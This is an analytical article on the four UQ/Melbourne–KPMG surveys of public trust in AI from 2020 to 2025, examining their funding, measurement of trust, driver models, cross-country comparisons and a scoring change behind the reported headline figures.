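# The University of Queensland and KPMG surveys of public trust in artificial intelligence, 2020 to 2025

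## The first surveys and how they measure trust, 2020 and 2021

Between 2020 and 2025 a team of Australian researchers published four surveys of what the public thinks about artificial intelligence (AI), each in partnership with KPMG, the international accounting and consulting network. Nicole Gillespie, a professor of management who studies trust in organisations, leads the team. She worked on the first three surveys at the University of Queensland with the research fellows Steve Lockey and Caitlin Curtis, and on the fourth at Melbourne Business School, part of the University of Melbourne.

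In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, the first report in the series, Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis (2020) set out to measure Australians' trust in AI and provide a benchmark for later years. They defined AI as computer systems that perform tasks, or make predictions, recommendations or decisions, that usually require human intelligence. The fourth report, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered 47 countries.

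| Report | Fieldwork | Published | Countries | People surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 June to 21 July 2020 | October 2020 | Australia | 2,575 |
| 2021 | 2020 | March 2021 | Australia, Canada, Germany, UK, US | over 6,000 |
| 2023 | September to October 2022 | February 2023 | 17 | over 17,000 |
| 2025 | November 2024 to January 2025 | April 2025 | 47 | over 48,000 |

The gap between fieldwork and publication matters most for the 2023 report, because its respondents answered shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Only the last of the four surveys was conducted after that release.

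### Who pays, and what KPMG stands to gain

KPMG funds the chair that Gillespie held at Queensland, the KPMG Chair in Organisational Trust. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, the 17-country study that Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues published in 2023, lists funding from the grant attached to that chair and from an Australian government research grant to the university's AI Collaboratory. KPMG firms and the University of Melbourne paid for the 2025 study. The 2020 report has no funding statement, but it names five KPMG advisers, including the firm's lead for AI capability, and acknowledges input from four KPMG partners.

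According to the 2023 study's statement on independence, the university team led the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. This is a meaningful division of labour, but "led" leaves open how much, if at all, KPMG staff commented on the questions or drafts.

KPMG sells advice on AI governance, so it could benefit from the reports' recommendation that organisations do more of it. UQ and KPMG have not hidden this connection. UQ Business School's *Trust issues* (2021) presented the five-country survey and *Achieving Trustworthy AI*, a guidance report from the same partnership, as a practical roadmap for organisations that want the public to trust their AI. The strategies it drew from the findings included independent ethical review boards.

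Much of the 2020 report would not help a consultancy sell its services to companies. The public had the least confidence in companies, and 76% of respondents thought that companies use AI for financial gain. The first recommendation on regulation was for stronger law, which companies cannot buy from a consultancy. If KPMG's interest influenced the survey, it more likely did so through the choice of questions. The results closest to KPMG's business, which also need the most care, concern five assurance mechanisms. These are steps an organisation can take to show that it uses AI responsibly, such as a code of conduct, an ethics certification and regular independent reviews. Between 71% and 80% of respondents agreed that each one would make them more willing to use an AI system. High agreement was close to guaranteed, because every item had the form "I would be more willing to use an AI system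 if..." and none included a cost or a drawback.

The university also had a stake in the results. Respondents trusted universities most to develop AI, and Lockey and colleagues suggested that companies and governments should partner with universities.

### Trust, trustworthiness and acceptance

These surveys distinguish between three terms that people often use interchangeably. *Trust* is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, by relying on its output or sharing data with it, because of positive expectations about it. *Perceived trustworthiness* is a person's belief that a system is accurate, helpful, safe and ethically sound, whether or not they would use it. *Acceptance* is how much a person accepts, approves of or embraces the use of AI.

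A hospital might use an AI system that compares patients' data with existing databases and recommends diagnoses to doctors. A patient could have no objection to the system and think it is probably accurate, but refuse to share her records with it and not want her treatment to depend on its recommendations. She accepts the system and thinks it is fairly trustworthy, but she does not trust it. A survey with a single question about "how you feel about AI" would not separate these attitudes.

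The researchers have not always separated trust from perceived trustworthiness. In their 2020 driver model, a statistical model of which beliefs predict trust, they treated perceived trustworthiness as part of trust.

To measure trust, the team asked each respondent eight questions beginning "How willing are you to...". Some measured reliance, meaning willingness to depend on a system's output, such as a recommendation or decision. The others measured information sharing, meaning willingness to give the system data. Respondents answered on a 7-point scale from "completely unwilling" (1) through "neither willing nor unwilling" (4) to "completely willing" (7). The full version of the questionnaire also has 14 questions on perceived trustworthiness and three on acceptance. The 2020 survey measured acceptance with only one question, so its acceptance figures have no exact equivalent in the later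 reports.

The percentages in the headlines come from averaging each person's eight answers and sorting people into groups. Under the cut-offs in the 2023 report, a mean from 3.50 to 4.50 counts as ambivalent, anything lower as unwilling and anything higher as willing. Take someone who answers "somewhat willing" (5) four times and "neither" (4) four times:

(5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4) ÷ 8 = 36 ÷ 8 = 4.5

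This person leans towards trust on half the questions and against it on none, but still counts as ambivalent. If one of the 4s were a 5, the total would be 37 and the mean 4.625, and the person would count as willing.

Ambivalence in this sense also covers two different states of mind. A mean of 4 can come from someone who has no view and answers 4 to everything, or from someone with two strong views who is completely willing to rely on AI (four 7s) and completely unwilling to give it data (four 1s).

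The 2020 report gives no numerical cut-offs. A key beside its chart groups the answer labels into three grades of "unwilling", three grades of "willing", and one neutral answer, "neither willing nor unwilling". An average of 4.5 does not clearly fit any of these groups. The team changed the scoring for the 2025 report, which affects how well its figures can be compared with the earlier ones.

The last piece of the design is random assignment. A person asked about "AI" may picture a film robot or a film recommendation. So for part of the 2020 questionnaire the team randomly gave each respondent either AI in general or one of four use cases to answer about:

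- **healthcare**, where doctors use a system's recommendations on diagnosis and treatment;
- **policing**, where a system predicts likely crime locations and types of offender;
- **human resources**, where managers use predictions of employees' performance in hiring and promotion;
- **investment**, where a system recommends shares to trade.

Respondents first read a short description of the system, which the team had written with help from specialists in each field. The team assigned the descriptions at random, so a difference between the groups larger than sampling noise reflects the kind of AI rather than differences between the people in each group. Where answers were similar across the four use cases, the researchers merged them into one category of "specific" systems.

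### Australia in 2020

The 2,575 respondents came from a research panel, a pool of people whom a survey company has already recruited. The sample matched official statistics on gender, age and state. The survey took place in the first winter of the COVID-19 pandemic, and as an unusual extra check, the researchers compared the share of respondents who had downloaded COVIDSafe, the federal contact-tracing app, with the share in an Australian National University survey. The two were within a percentage point of each other. This suggests the sample was typical in one behaviour that involves both technology and trust in government, but people who join survey panels may still be more at ease with technology than people who do not.

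| Australians in 2020 | AI in general | Specific systems |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust | 31% | 27% |
| Neutral | 30% | 27% |
| Unwilling to trust | 39% | 46% |
| Agree that AI has the ability to give accurate, reliable output | 56% | 44% |
| Agree that AI operates with integrity and humanity | 33% | 42% |
| Support its development and use | 57% | 41% |
| Think the benefits outweigh the risks | 43% | 32% |

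For AI in general, 56% of respondents thought it capable, while 31% were willing to trust it. The separate definitions are meant to capture this difference. Respondents were slightly less willing to give AI their data (45% unwilling) than to rely on its output (40% unwilling).

Specific systems did worse than AI in general on every row of the table except one. People were more willing to believe that a specific system respects ethical principles and users' rights than that AI in general does. Lockey and colleagues suggest that a specific application is easier to judge, while stereotypes influence answers about AI in general. Support also varied within the merged category, from 49% for healthcare AI to 34% for human resources AI, a wider gap than most of the differences in the table.

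The report's text overstates opposition to AI in general. It gives figures of 57% in support, 28% opposed and 26% ambivalent, which add up to 111%. The chart shows that 17% opposed AI in general, and that the 28% figure is for the specific systems.

To measure acceptance, the survey asked respondents to pick one of five statements. Seven per cent chose "I reject AI", 28% "I tolerate AI", 42% "I accept AI", 16% "I approve AI" and 7% "I embrace AI". Undecided people are likely to choose the middle option, "I accept AI", so the 42% may not reflect much enthusiasm. In total, 23% chose "approve" or "embrace", though Player (2020) gave that figure as 25% in the trade press article *AI has a credibility problem*.

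The respondents had generally thought little about AI. Only 51% recalled hearing, reading or seeing anything about it in the previous year, 61% rated their own understanding as low, and 81% were completely unaware of its use in the four domains. Most of the people assigned to predictive policing or investment AI were reacting to a description they had read a moment earlier. Their reactions were real, but a little news coverage could have changed them.

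Respondents probably based their views of institutions on longer experience. 55% had high or complete confidence in Australian universities and research institutions to develop and use AI in the public's interest, and 51% had the same confidence in the defence forces. The figure was 34% for technology companies, 28% for the federal government and lowest, at 24%, for other commercial organisations, such as banks and retailers. Only 19% had this level of confidence in commercial organisations to regulate AI.

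Among people under 40, 36% were willing to trust AI, compared with 23% of those aged 56 and over. Trust did not differ by gender, income or region.

### Where the 96% came from

The 2020 report found that 96% of Australians expected AI to be regulated. Player repeated the figure as "almost all" within days of the report's publication.

Respondents completed the sentence "AI should be regulated by" by ticking as many of the listed endings as they liked. Of these respondents, 66% chose the government, 60% co-regulation by industry and government, 59% existing regulators and 42% industry. The last option was "Regulation is not needed", which 4% ticked. The 96% figure is the share who did not tick that option, as no question directly asked whether AI should be regulated.

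The figure is therefore a remainder, which includes both people who wanted a new law and people who ticked only "industry" and would be content for companies to police themselves. The wording also takes regulation for granted and goes straight to who should do it, and the published results show no "don't know" option. Many people must have had no opinion, since half the population could not recall hearing of AI in the past year.

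In the later reports, about 70% favour regulation. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, for instance, gives the 2025 result as 70% believing that regulation is needed. That figure counts only people who affirmed the need for regulation, whereas the 96% included anyone who left one box empty. There is no evidence that public demand for regulation fell by the roughly 25 points separating the two figures.

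Other answers from 2020 show more clearly what people thought of the rules. Between 43% and 47% disagreed with each of five statements describing current laws and safeguards as adequate, while 25% to 32% agreed. Two-thirds wanted the government to regulate AI, but only 32% had high confidence in the federal government to do it well.

### Five countries in 2021

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence: A Five Country Study*, by Gillespie, Lockey and Curtis, followed in March 2021. It extended the work to Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and had over 6,000 respondents, including the Australians.

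The result reached the public mainly through one sentence in a press release that June, in which the University of Queensland (2021) announced that 72% of people "don't trust" AI, "with Australians leading the pack". The 72% includes people who were ambivalent as well as those who were unwilling to trust AI, although a reader would naturally take it to mean that all of them distrust it. The other 28% were willing to trust AI.

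The Australian figures from 2020 show how much wording can inflate reported distrust. Counted in the same way, 69% of Australians "didn't trust" AI in general, but that figure combines the 39% who were unwilling to trust it with the 30% who were neutral. Grouping the neutral respondents with the willing ones, and reporting that 61% of Australians did not distrust AI, would have been just as misleading.

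The release offers little support for the claim about Australians leading the pack. Its only comparison is that 61% of Australians believed AI would eliminate more jobs than it would create, against 47% across the five countries. This measures pessimism about employment, which can accompany low trust but is not the same thing.

Otherwise the five-country results resemble the Australian ones. People were comfortable with AI that automates tasks, had more confidence in universities and research institutions than in other bodies, and suspected that most organisations use AI to cut labour costs. While 76% used social media, 59% did not know that social media uses AI. Because 95% expected organisations to uphold ethical principles for AI, that result does little to distinguish one respondent from another. Respondents to the 2020 survey had also given high importance to nearly everything they were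 asked about, from 83% to 91% for each of eight principles of trustworthy AI, since the question did not make them choose among the principles.

According to the University of Queensland, Gillespie attributed distrust to low awareness and understanding of when and how AI is used. The surveys can show that people who know more about AI tend to trust it more, but not that teaching people about AI would raise their trust, because people who already favor a technology are also more likely to read about it. In the 2020 driver model, familiarity also had the weakest link to trust of the four main beliefs, much weaker than the belief that current safeguards are adequate.

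The wider survey made it harder to treat low trust in AI as peculiar to Australia, and it gave the team a baseline for measuring change in the same five countries by 2022. All five are rich Western democracies, and four are mainly English-speaking, so the first two surveys could not show whether people elsewhere were as wary of AI.

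## The 17-country survey published in 2023

The third survey added twelve countries to the original five: Brazil, China, Estonia, Finland, France, India, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea. The team picked countries that lead their regions in AI activity and readiness, so the 17 do not represent the world as a whole. A total of 17,193 people, about 1,000 in each country, took part in September and October 2022.

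Respondents came from online panels supplied by the survey company Qualtrics. Translators put the questionnaire into the local languages, and different translators put it back into English, which helps catch changes in meaning. Each respondent answered questions about one of five use cases, chosen at random: AI in general, healthcare, human resources, public safety and security, or recommender systems that suggest things to consumers.

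The University of Queensland's press release of 22 February 2023, *Most Australians don't trust AI in the workplace*, mentions only near the end that the survey predated ChatGPT.

### Trust and regulation across the 17 countries

Overall, 39% of respondents were willing to trust AI, 32% were ambivalent and 29% were unwilling. The share willing to trust AI ranged from 75% in India to 16% in Finland. It varied much less by use case, with 44% willing to trust healthcare AI and 34% willing to trust human resources AI.

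The 39% figure gives each country equal weight, so Estonia, with 1.3 million people, counts as much as India, with 1.4 billion. Weighting by population would raise the figure well above half, because most people in the 17 countries live in India or China, and 67% of Chinese respondents were also willing to trust AI. But the weighted figure would depend even more on the Indian sample, which has its own problems.

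Among respondents, 71% thought AI regulation was necessary, with a majority in every country except India. Only 39% thought current safeguards were enough to make AI use safe, from 80% in India to 13% in Japan. The 71% includes people who thought current safeguards were enough, so it is not the share who want new laws. At least 10% of respondents must have given both answers, because the two percentages add up to 110. In China, where 56% thought regulation necessary and 74% were satisfied with current safeguards, at least 30% did.

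Respondents could support more than one kind of regulator, and many did. Gillespie said in the press release that the community expects an independent regulator rather than reliance on industry governance. In Australia 72% supported a dedicated AI regulator, but 72% also supported regulation by the government or existing regulators. The country findings that Gillespie and colleagues published from the 2023 study show that most respondents in France and Brazil supported industry regulation. In France 54% supported it, compared with 64% for a dedicated regulator. In Brazil it had more support than a dedicated regulator, by 78% to 66%. Respondents seem to have been indicating which arrangements they found acceptable, which is weak evidence of which one they would choose.

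### The rise in trust from 2020 to 2022

In the five countries covered by the 2021 report, the share of people willing to trust AI in general rose from 28% to 36% in two years. If respondents were split equally among the five use cases, the 2022 figure comes from about 1,000 people, or 200 per country. That sample is large enough to establish a rise across the five countries combined, but too small to estimate the rise precisely in any one country.

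Awareness of AI, and of its use in common applications, also rose in all five countries. According to Gillespie and colleagues, people's views on whether laws and safeguards were adequate did not change, and neither did their confidence in the organisations that develop, use and govern AI. These beliefs rank as the most important for trust in the team's driver model.

### How the driver model works

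The driver model is a structural equation model, a method for fitting several linked regressions to survey answers at once. The work goes in four steps:

1. The researchers combine related questions. Answers to several questions about the benefits of AI, for example, go into one score, which keeps what the answers have in common and drops the noise peculiar to each question.
2. They draw arrows between the scores to show which belief is supposed to influence which. The arrows come from theory.
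3. Software estimates a number for each arrow, choosing the numbers that best reproduce the correlations in the data.
4. The researchers check how close the match is, and may revise the model if it is poor.

The numbers are standardised coefficients, which put every score on the same scale by measuring it in standard deviations. A standard deviation is a unit of spread. On a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. A coefficient of 0.50 means that someone one standard deviation above average on a belief should be half a standard deviation above average on trust, if their other beliefs in the model are average.

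The 2023 model has four pathways to trust. The institutional pathway combines perceived safeguards with confidence in government and commercial organisations. The motivational pathway covers the expected benefits of AI, the uncertainty pathway covers its perceived risks, and the knowledge pathway covers understanding of AI and skill with digital technology. Leaving out the error terms, which stand for everything the model omits, the estimates were:

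trust = (0.50 × institutional) + (0.37 × benefits) − (0.14 × risks) + (0.12 × knowledge)

acceptance = 0.87 × trust

If a respondent is one standard deviation above average in both confidence in institutions and worry about risks, and average otherwise, her confidence raises her predicted trust by 0.50 standard deviations and her worry lowers it by only 0.14. Her predicted trust is therefore 0.36 standard deviations above average, and her predicted acceptance is 0.87 × 0.36 = 0.31 above.

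The 2020 version, which the team fitted only to Australian data, had a different set of predictors: perceived safeguards, the expected effect of AI on jobs, uncertainty about its effect on society, and familiarity with AI. Perceived safeguards were the strongest predictor in that version too. When the team re-estimated the model with the 47-country data in the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), one figure changed a great deal.

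| Standardised coefficient | 2023 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional to trust | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Benefits to trust | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Risks to trust | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Knowledge to trust | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Trust to acceptance | 0.87 | 0.43 |

The estimated effect of trust on acceptance was half as large in the 2025 model as in the 2023 model, probably because the team changed the model. In the 2023 version, beliefs affected acceptance only through trust. The 2025 version also has direct paths from each belief to acceptance, with coefficients of 0.17 for institutional beliefs, 0.22 for benefits, −0.05 for risks and 0.12 for knowledge. These paths now account for some of the effect that previously passed through trust.

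The total links from institutional beliefs and from benefits to acceptance barely changed between the two surveys. For institutional beliefs, the total was 0.50 × 0.87 = 0.44 in 2023 and (0.62 × 0.43) + 0.17 = 0.44 in 2025. For benefits, it was 0.32 both times. The order of importance looks robust, with institutional beliefs first and benefits second. How much of their effect goes through trust depends heavily on which paths the model includes, so the 0.87 is poor support for the claim that trust is central to acceptance.

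### Whether safeguards produce trust

The team calls these beliefs "drivers", which could lead policymakers to conclude that better safeguards would raise trust. The data cannot establish this, because each respondent answered every question in a single sitting, and a model in which trust affects perceptions of safeguards can fit the same correlations just as well. People who already trust AI may judge the law more favourably. It is also possible that people who think well of institutions and new technology in general answer both sets of questions favourably, without either belief causing the other.

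In the methods appendix to the 2025 report, the researchers write that "causality between concepts cannot and should not be inferred". But in the main text, about forty pages earlier, they describe institutional factors as the strongest drivers of trust and refer to these factors' influence on it.

There is good reason to suspect that much of the link runs the other way or comes from a common cause. The University of Melbourne and KPMG also found that most people do not know of any law or policy in their country that applies to AI. Their views on whether the laws are adequate are therefore probably based on a general feeling about AI or government rather than on study of the laws.

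Part of the link may also come from overlap between the survey questions. In the 2025 model, the trust score includes perceived trustworthiness, which the team measured partly by asking whether AI applications are safe and secure to use. The institutional score includes the belief that current rules make AI use safe. A person who thinks AI is safe has reason to answer both sets of questions positively. This overlap would help explain why the model accounts for 79% of the variation in trust, which is unusually high for survey attitudes.

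The institutional score combines views of the law with confidence in the organisations that use AI, so a bank that won its customers' confidence would raise the score without any change in the law. Even if the 0.50 is read as causal, it is therefore not the effect of regulation.

The change from 2020 to 2022 offers a rough test of whether institutional beliefs are the main driver of trust. If trust follows a bell curve of constant width, a rise from 28% to 36% is a shift of about 0.22 standard deviations. Institutional beliefs did not change, so they cannot have caused it. Knowledge did rise, but with a coefficient of 0.12 it would have had to rise by nearly two standard deviations to explain the shift alone, which would make the average person of 2022 more knowledgeable than about 97% of the public of 2020. Expected benefits would have had to rise by only 0.6 standard deviations. Stronger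 safeguards might still raise trust, but trust can evidently change considerably without a change in its supposed main driver. The 2025 report found that average views of the law were flat again over the next two years, when trust fell.

A survey in China suggests that the list of drivers is incomplete. *Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covered 2,187 people and 19 possible influences on trust. Beliefs about the AI itself mattered most, especially whether it seemed warm and competent. The driver model has no separate pathway for such beliefs, and in the 2020 and 2025 versions the team counted perceived trustworthiness as part of trust. The team could therefore hardly have found that the qualities of an AI system matter more than the institutions around it. The Chinese survey also collected its data at a single point in time, so it has the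 same difficulty establishing cause and effect.

An experiment would provide stronger evidence than another statistical model. The team already assigns use cases to respondents at random, so it could also tell a randomly chosen half of them about a real law before asking whether they trust AI.

### The gap between the BICS countries and the rest

The widest differences in the 2023 report separate Brazil, India, China and South Africa, which the team calls the BICS countries, from most of the other 13 countries. The table gives the shares for seven of the 17.

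| % of respondents | Willing to trust | Accept AI | Think safeguards suffice | Concerned about risks | Find AI's impact unpredictable | Know common applications use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 67 | 95 | 74 | 70 | 63 | 70 |
| Brazil | 56 | 87 | 52 | 75 | 55 | 66 |
| Australia | 34 | 55 | 35 | 81 | 71 | 57 |
| Canada | 32 | 56 | 28 | 71 | 70 | 58 |
| France | 31 | 65 | 29 | 76 | 59 | 52 |
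| Estonia | 26 | 73 | 38 | 71 | 65 | 58 |
| Finland | 16 | 63 | 25 | 76 | 67 | 68 |

The team at first described this as a contrast with "western countries". That leaves out Japan, which was below Canada both in acceptance and in satisfaction with safeguards. In *Trust in AI*, a book chapter about the same 17,193 people, Lockey and Gillespie (2025) refer instead to low trust in advanced economies, which fits better.

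Other pollsters have found a similar gap between countries. Edelman (2025), a communications consultancy, reported enthusiasm in Brazil and China and scepticism in the US, the UK and Germany. *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (Ipsos, 2025) surveyed 30 countries and linked excitement about AI to people's economic outlook, which suggests that some of the gap may reflect general optimism. Because the polls agree, the gap is unlikely to come from one team's questionnaire. It could still come from the samples, since polls that recruit online in the same countries can miss the same people.

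About 89% of the Indian respondents had a degree, compared with roughly one in ten Indian adults. The researchers report, however, that the gap between the BICS countries and the rest remains when they control for age and education, in effect comparing people of similar age and schooling across countries.

A rough calculation supports them on education. Among Australians, 42% of graduates and 27% of others were willing to trust AI, a difference of 15 points. If the difference were the same in India, a sample with 10% graduates instead of 89% would lower Indian trust from 75% to about 63%, still nearly twice the Australian figure.

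But both the calculation and the statistical control assume that the Indians without degrees in the sample resemble the country's other non-graduates. The sample included only about 110 Indians without degrees, all members of an online panel. A farm labourer who does not use the internet could not have taken part, and adjusting for schooling does not correct for his absence. Panel members in poorer countries also tend to live in cities and to be better off than the general population.

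Income could affect the Indian results a lot. In the 2025 survey, high earners were about twice as likely as low earners to trust AI, and 69% of high earners thought current regulation was sufficient, compared with 28% of low earners. Those figures pool all 47 countries, so they may partly reflect where the people who call themselves high earners live. Still, if the Indian panel consisted mainly of well-off city dwellers, it would overstate both trust in AI and satisfaction with the law, and controlling for age and education would remove only some of the error.

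National differences in how people use rating scales are a separate problem. Survey researchers have long known that people in some countries agree more readily with any statement, while others favour the ends of a scale or, notably in Japan, the middle. This matters for the trust results because respondents count as willing only if their mean score is above 4.5 on a 7-point scale. Two people with the same opinion can therefore be classified differently if one habitually answers "somewhat willing" and the other "neither".

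The table provides a partial check on whether Chinese and Brazilian respondents simply tend to agree with survey statements. If they did, they should also have agreed more often with the negative ones. But 70% of Chinese and 75% of Brazilian respondents were concerned about risks, compared with 71% to 81% in the other five countries, and they were no more likely than the rest to find AI's impact unpredictable. A tendency to agree therefore cannot explain most of the gap.

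Reluctance to criticise is harder to rule out. In China 99% of respondents expected benefits from AI, and 99% had moderate or high confidence in the government to develop and govern it. Such near-unanimity about a government that can be risky to criticise is a reason to treat the Chinese figures on institutions with particular caution. The BICS countries probably do differ from the richer ones, but the size of the difference is much less certain than the published percentages suggest.

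### Finland, informed and distrustful

Finns trusted AI less than people in any other country in the 2023 survey, even though they were among the most knowledgeable about it. 57% of Finns said they understood AI and when it is in use, a higher share than in other Western countries. When asked whether common applications use AI, 68% knew that they do, behind only China and Singapore. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that Finland's early national AI strategy and its investment in public education may explain why Finns differ from other Europeans in their knowledge of AI.

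This is consistent with the 0.12 coefficient in the driver model, which describes differences between individuals. A Finn who knows a lot about AI may well trust it more than a Finn who knows little, even though both trust it less than a typical Brazilian. But the Finnish result undermines the inference from individuals to countries, that a government can raise public trust in AI by teaching people about it. People who learn about AI also learn where it fails, and a well-informed public could reasonably decide not to depend on it.

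The institutional pathway only partly explains why Finland ranked last in trust in AI. Just 25% of Finns thought current safeguards were sufficient, as the model predicts. But 73% had moderate or high confidence in their government to develop and govern AI, and 60% to 64% had the same confidence in companies, which should have placed Finland higher.

Finland had the least trust in AI, but 63% of Finns accepted it, a higher share than in Australia or Canada. This is surprising because the coefficient between trust and acceptance was 0.87. Estonia shows the same pattern, with 26% trusting AI and 73% accepting it. The two measures use different questions and cut-offs, so the gap between them means little in any single country, but it is 47 points in both Finland and Estonia, compared with 21 in Australia.

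Finns and Estonians may be content for AI to exist but reluctant to depend on it themselves, which is the distinction the team's definitions were meant to capture. Translation may also explain the result, because Finnish and Estonian are closely related and their phrases for being "willing to rely on" something may imply a stronger commitment than the English phrase does. Back-translation catches a wrong meaning more easily than a difference in strength. Interviews with Finnish and Estonian respondents about how they understood the questions could help separate the two explanations.

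## The 47-country survey of 2025 and the reported fall in trust

By the time of the fourth survey, Gillespie and Lockey had moved to Melbourne Business School, where the University of Melbourne and KPMG Australia run a Chair in Trust partnership. Gillespie and colleagues describe KPMG's role in more detail than before. They sought comments at several stages from an advisory group that included KPMG International's global head of AI, and they state that they kept control of the research and reporting.

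In total, 48,340 people took part between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with 1,001 to 1,098 in each country. The 47 countries include all 17 from the previous survey. The International Monetary Fund classifies 30 of the 47 as advanced economies and 17 as emerging ones. Dynata replaced Qualtrics as the supplier of the online panels. Each respondent answered about one of four use cases: AI in general, healthcare AI, human resources AI or generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The team added generative AI for this survey and dropped public safety and recommender systems.

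### Trust, acceptance and use

Overall, 46% of respondents were willing to trust AI, 19% were ambivalent and 35% were unwilling. The share willing to trust it was 39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones. Healthcare AI was the most trusted use case, at 52%, and ranked first in 42 of the 47 countries. Trust in generative AI (44%) was similar to trust in AI in general (45%) and human resources AI (42%), although generative AI was the only one of the three specific systems that large numbers of people had used.

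More people agreed that AI systems can give accurate output and a helpful service (65%) than agreed that they are safe and ethically sound (52%).

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, suggest that people in emerging economies trust AI more because they have more to gain from it. The survey offers some support for this. In emerging economies, 82% of those with experience of AI had seen or experienced benefits, compared with 65% in advanced economies, while concern about the risks was almost identical (78% and 79%). However, the samples in emerging economies again had too many graduates and city dwellers, who may be the best placed to benefit.

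According to the report's summary, 54% of people are wary of trusting AI but 72% accept its use. The contrast depends partly on the team's decision to count middle answers as wariness in the first figure and as acceptance in the second. The 54% combines the 35% who were unwilling to trust AI with the 19% who were neutral, and the 72% combines the 33% who had high acceptance with the 39% who accepted AI "moderately". Without the middle answers, 46% trusted AI and 33% had high acceptance. The team had some reason to treat the middle answers differently, since "moderately" expresses a degree of acceptance and "neither willing nor unwilling" expresses no trust. Even so, these figures are weak evidence that acceptance is much more common than trust.

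The report's definition of regular use is also broad. The 66% counted as regular users include people who use AI tools only every few months. A smaller group, 38%, use them weekly or daily.

### Support for regulation

Seventy per cent of respondents thought AI regulation was needed, 17% thought it was not and 13% were unsure. Support ranged from 48% in India to 86% in Finland. Only 43% thought current laws and safeguards were adequate. In advanced economies, 20% agreed that there is already too much regulation of AI. In emerging economies 38% agreed, slightly more than the 32% who disagreed. People can therefore support regulating AI and still want less regulation than they have.

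| Who should regulate AI? | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 76% | 15% | 9% |
| Industry, government and regulators together | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| Government or existing regulators | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Industry that uses or develops AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64% | 21% | 15% |

Gillespie and colleagues conclude that people prefer government regulation or co-regulation to an independent regulator, but in 2023 Gillespie told the Australian press that the community expected an independent regulator. The evidence for the new ranking is weak. Respondents again did not have to choose between the options, and the independent regulator trails the government option by only five points. Almost the same share opposed each of these two options, so most of the gap comes from neutral answers. Many people may not have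 known what a dedicated AI regulator would do.

The highest figure on regulation is the 87% who, according to the report, want laws against AI-generated misinformation. It averages agreement with three statements, only one of which is about law. The other two call on news and social media companies to check facts more thoroughly and to make AI-generated content detectable. Agreement with each of the three was between 86% and 88%, so the average fairly represents the level of support. But no statement mentioned a drawback, such as the risk that a government would use a misinformation law against its critics.

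The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, three months before fieldwork began, so the survey offered a chance to see whether a major new law reassures people. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in countries under the Act were no more likely than people in other advanced economies to think safeguards adequate or to know of a law that applied to AI. They explain this by the Act's timing, since its first practical obligations began only on 2 February 2025, just after the survey closed. This is plausible, and it makes the result a poor test of what the law can do once companies have to obey it. The result does show that passing a law is not enough to change how people see safeguards when few have heard of it. Across all 47 countries, 83% of respondents knew of no law, regulation or policy on AI in their country.

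### AI at work

Among employees, 58% said they used AI at work at least every few months, and 31% used it weekly or daily. The most quoted workplace finding is that 66% of those who use AI have relied on its output without evaluating it. That includes 24% who do so rarely, leaving 42% who do so at least sometimes. The question also did not distinguish between asking a chatbot to shorten an email and asking it for the figures in a financial report. But 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, so at least some of this unchecked reliance probably led to errors.

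All these figures are self-reported. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may hide behaviour that makes them look bad, so the true rates could be higher. Employees may also not know when a tool uses AI, or whether their employer has a policy on it.

Employees whose organisations had banned generative AI were the most likely to report breaking rules or uploading sensitive material (67%, compared with 33% where there was no policy), so the team suggests that bans may be ineffective. The same caution applies to this inference. Employees without a policy have fewer rules to break, and some employers may have introduced bans because staff were already misusing AI.

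### Why the headline rose

The headline share of people willing to trust AI rose from 39% in the 2023 report to 46% in the 2025 report, but Gillespie and colleagues report that trust fell. The two figures are not comparable, and most of the rise probably comes from a change in scoring.

Average trust scores did not rise between 2022 and 2024. The published country means average about 4.1 out of 7 for both the 17 countries surveyed in 2022 and the 47 surveyed in 2024. For the original 17 countries alone, the 2024 average is 4.0.

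The new countries and use cases therefore explain little. Emerging economies made up 4 of the 17 countries in 2022 and 17 of the 47 in 2024, which raised the average by only about 0.1. Generative AI scored close to the average of the other use cases, so adding it made almost no difference.

The middle group shrank from 32% to 19% while both of the other groups grew, which suggests that the scoring changed. The unwilling share rose from 29% to 35%, which would be odd if the public had simply become more trusting. In the 2023 report, a mean from 3.50 to 4.50 counted as ambivalent. The 2025 report gives no numerical cut-offs for trust beside the charts or in its appendix on methods. The team seems to have counted individual answers instead of people, so that only the answer "neither willing nor unwilling" was ambivalent. A note to the chart on safeguards describes this method, and the trust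 figures fit it. For healthcare AI, 57% were willing to share information and 48% were willing to rely on the output, and the published figure for trust, 52%, is about halfway between.

The effect is easiest to see for one person. Suppose that in 2022 her mean was 4.5, from four answers of "somewhat willing" (5) and four of "neither" (4), so she added nothing to the share willing to trust. The 2025 scale has seven questions, including a direct one about willingness to "trust AI systems". Suppose she now answers 5 to three of them and 4 to the other four:

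(5 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4) ÷ 7 = 31 ÷ 7 = 4.43

Her trust has fallen slightly. But if the team counts individual answers, three of her seven are now "willing", which raises her contribution to the headline figure from zero to 43%.

Something like this appears to have happened in Australia. The share willing to trust AI rose from 34% to 36%, while the mean for overall trust fell from 3.9 to 3.6. A reader comparing only the headline shares would conclude that Australians had become slightly more trusting, although the average answer had moved clearly towards distrust. Other countries show the same mismatch between the headline share and the reliance score, which the team calculated the same way for both years.

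| Country | Willing to trust, 2022 | Willing to trust, 2024 | Mean reliance, 2022 | Mean reliance, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 76% | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| China | 67% | 68% | 5.3 | 4.9 |
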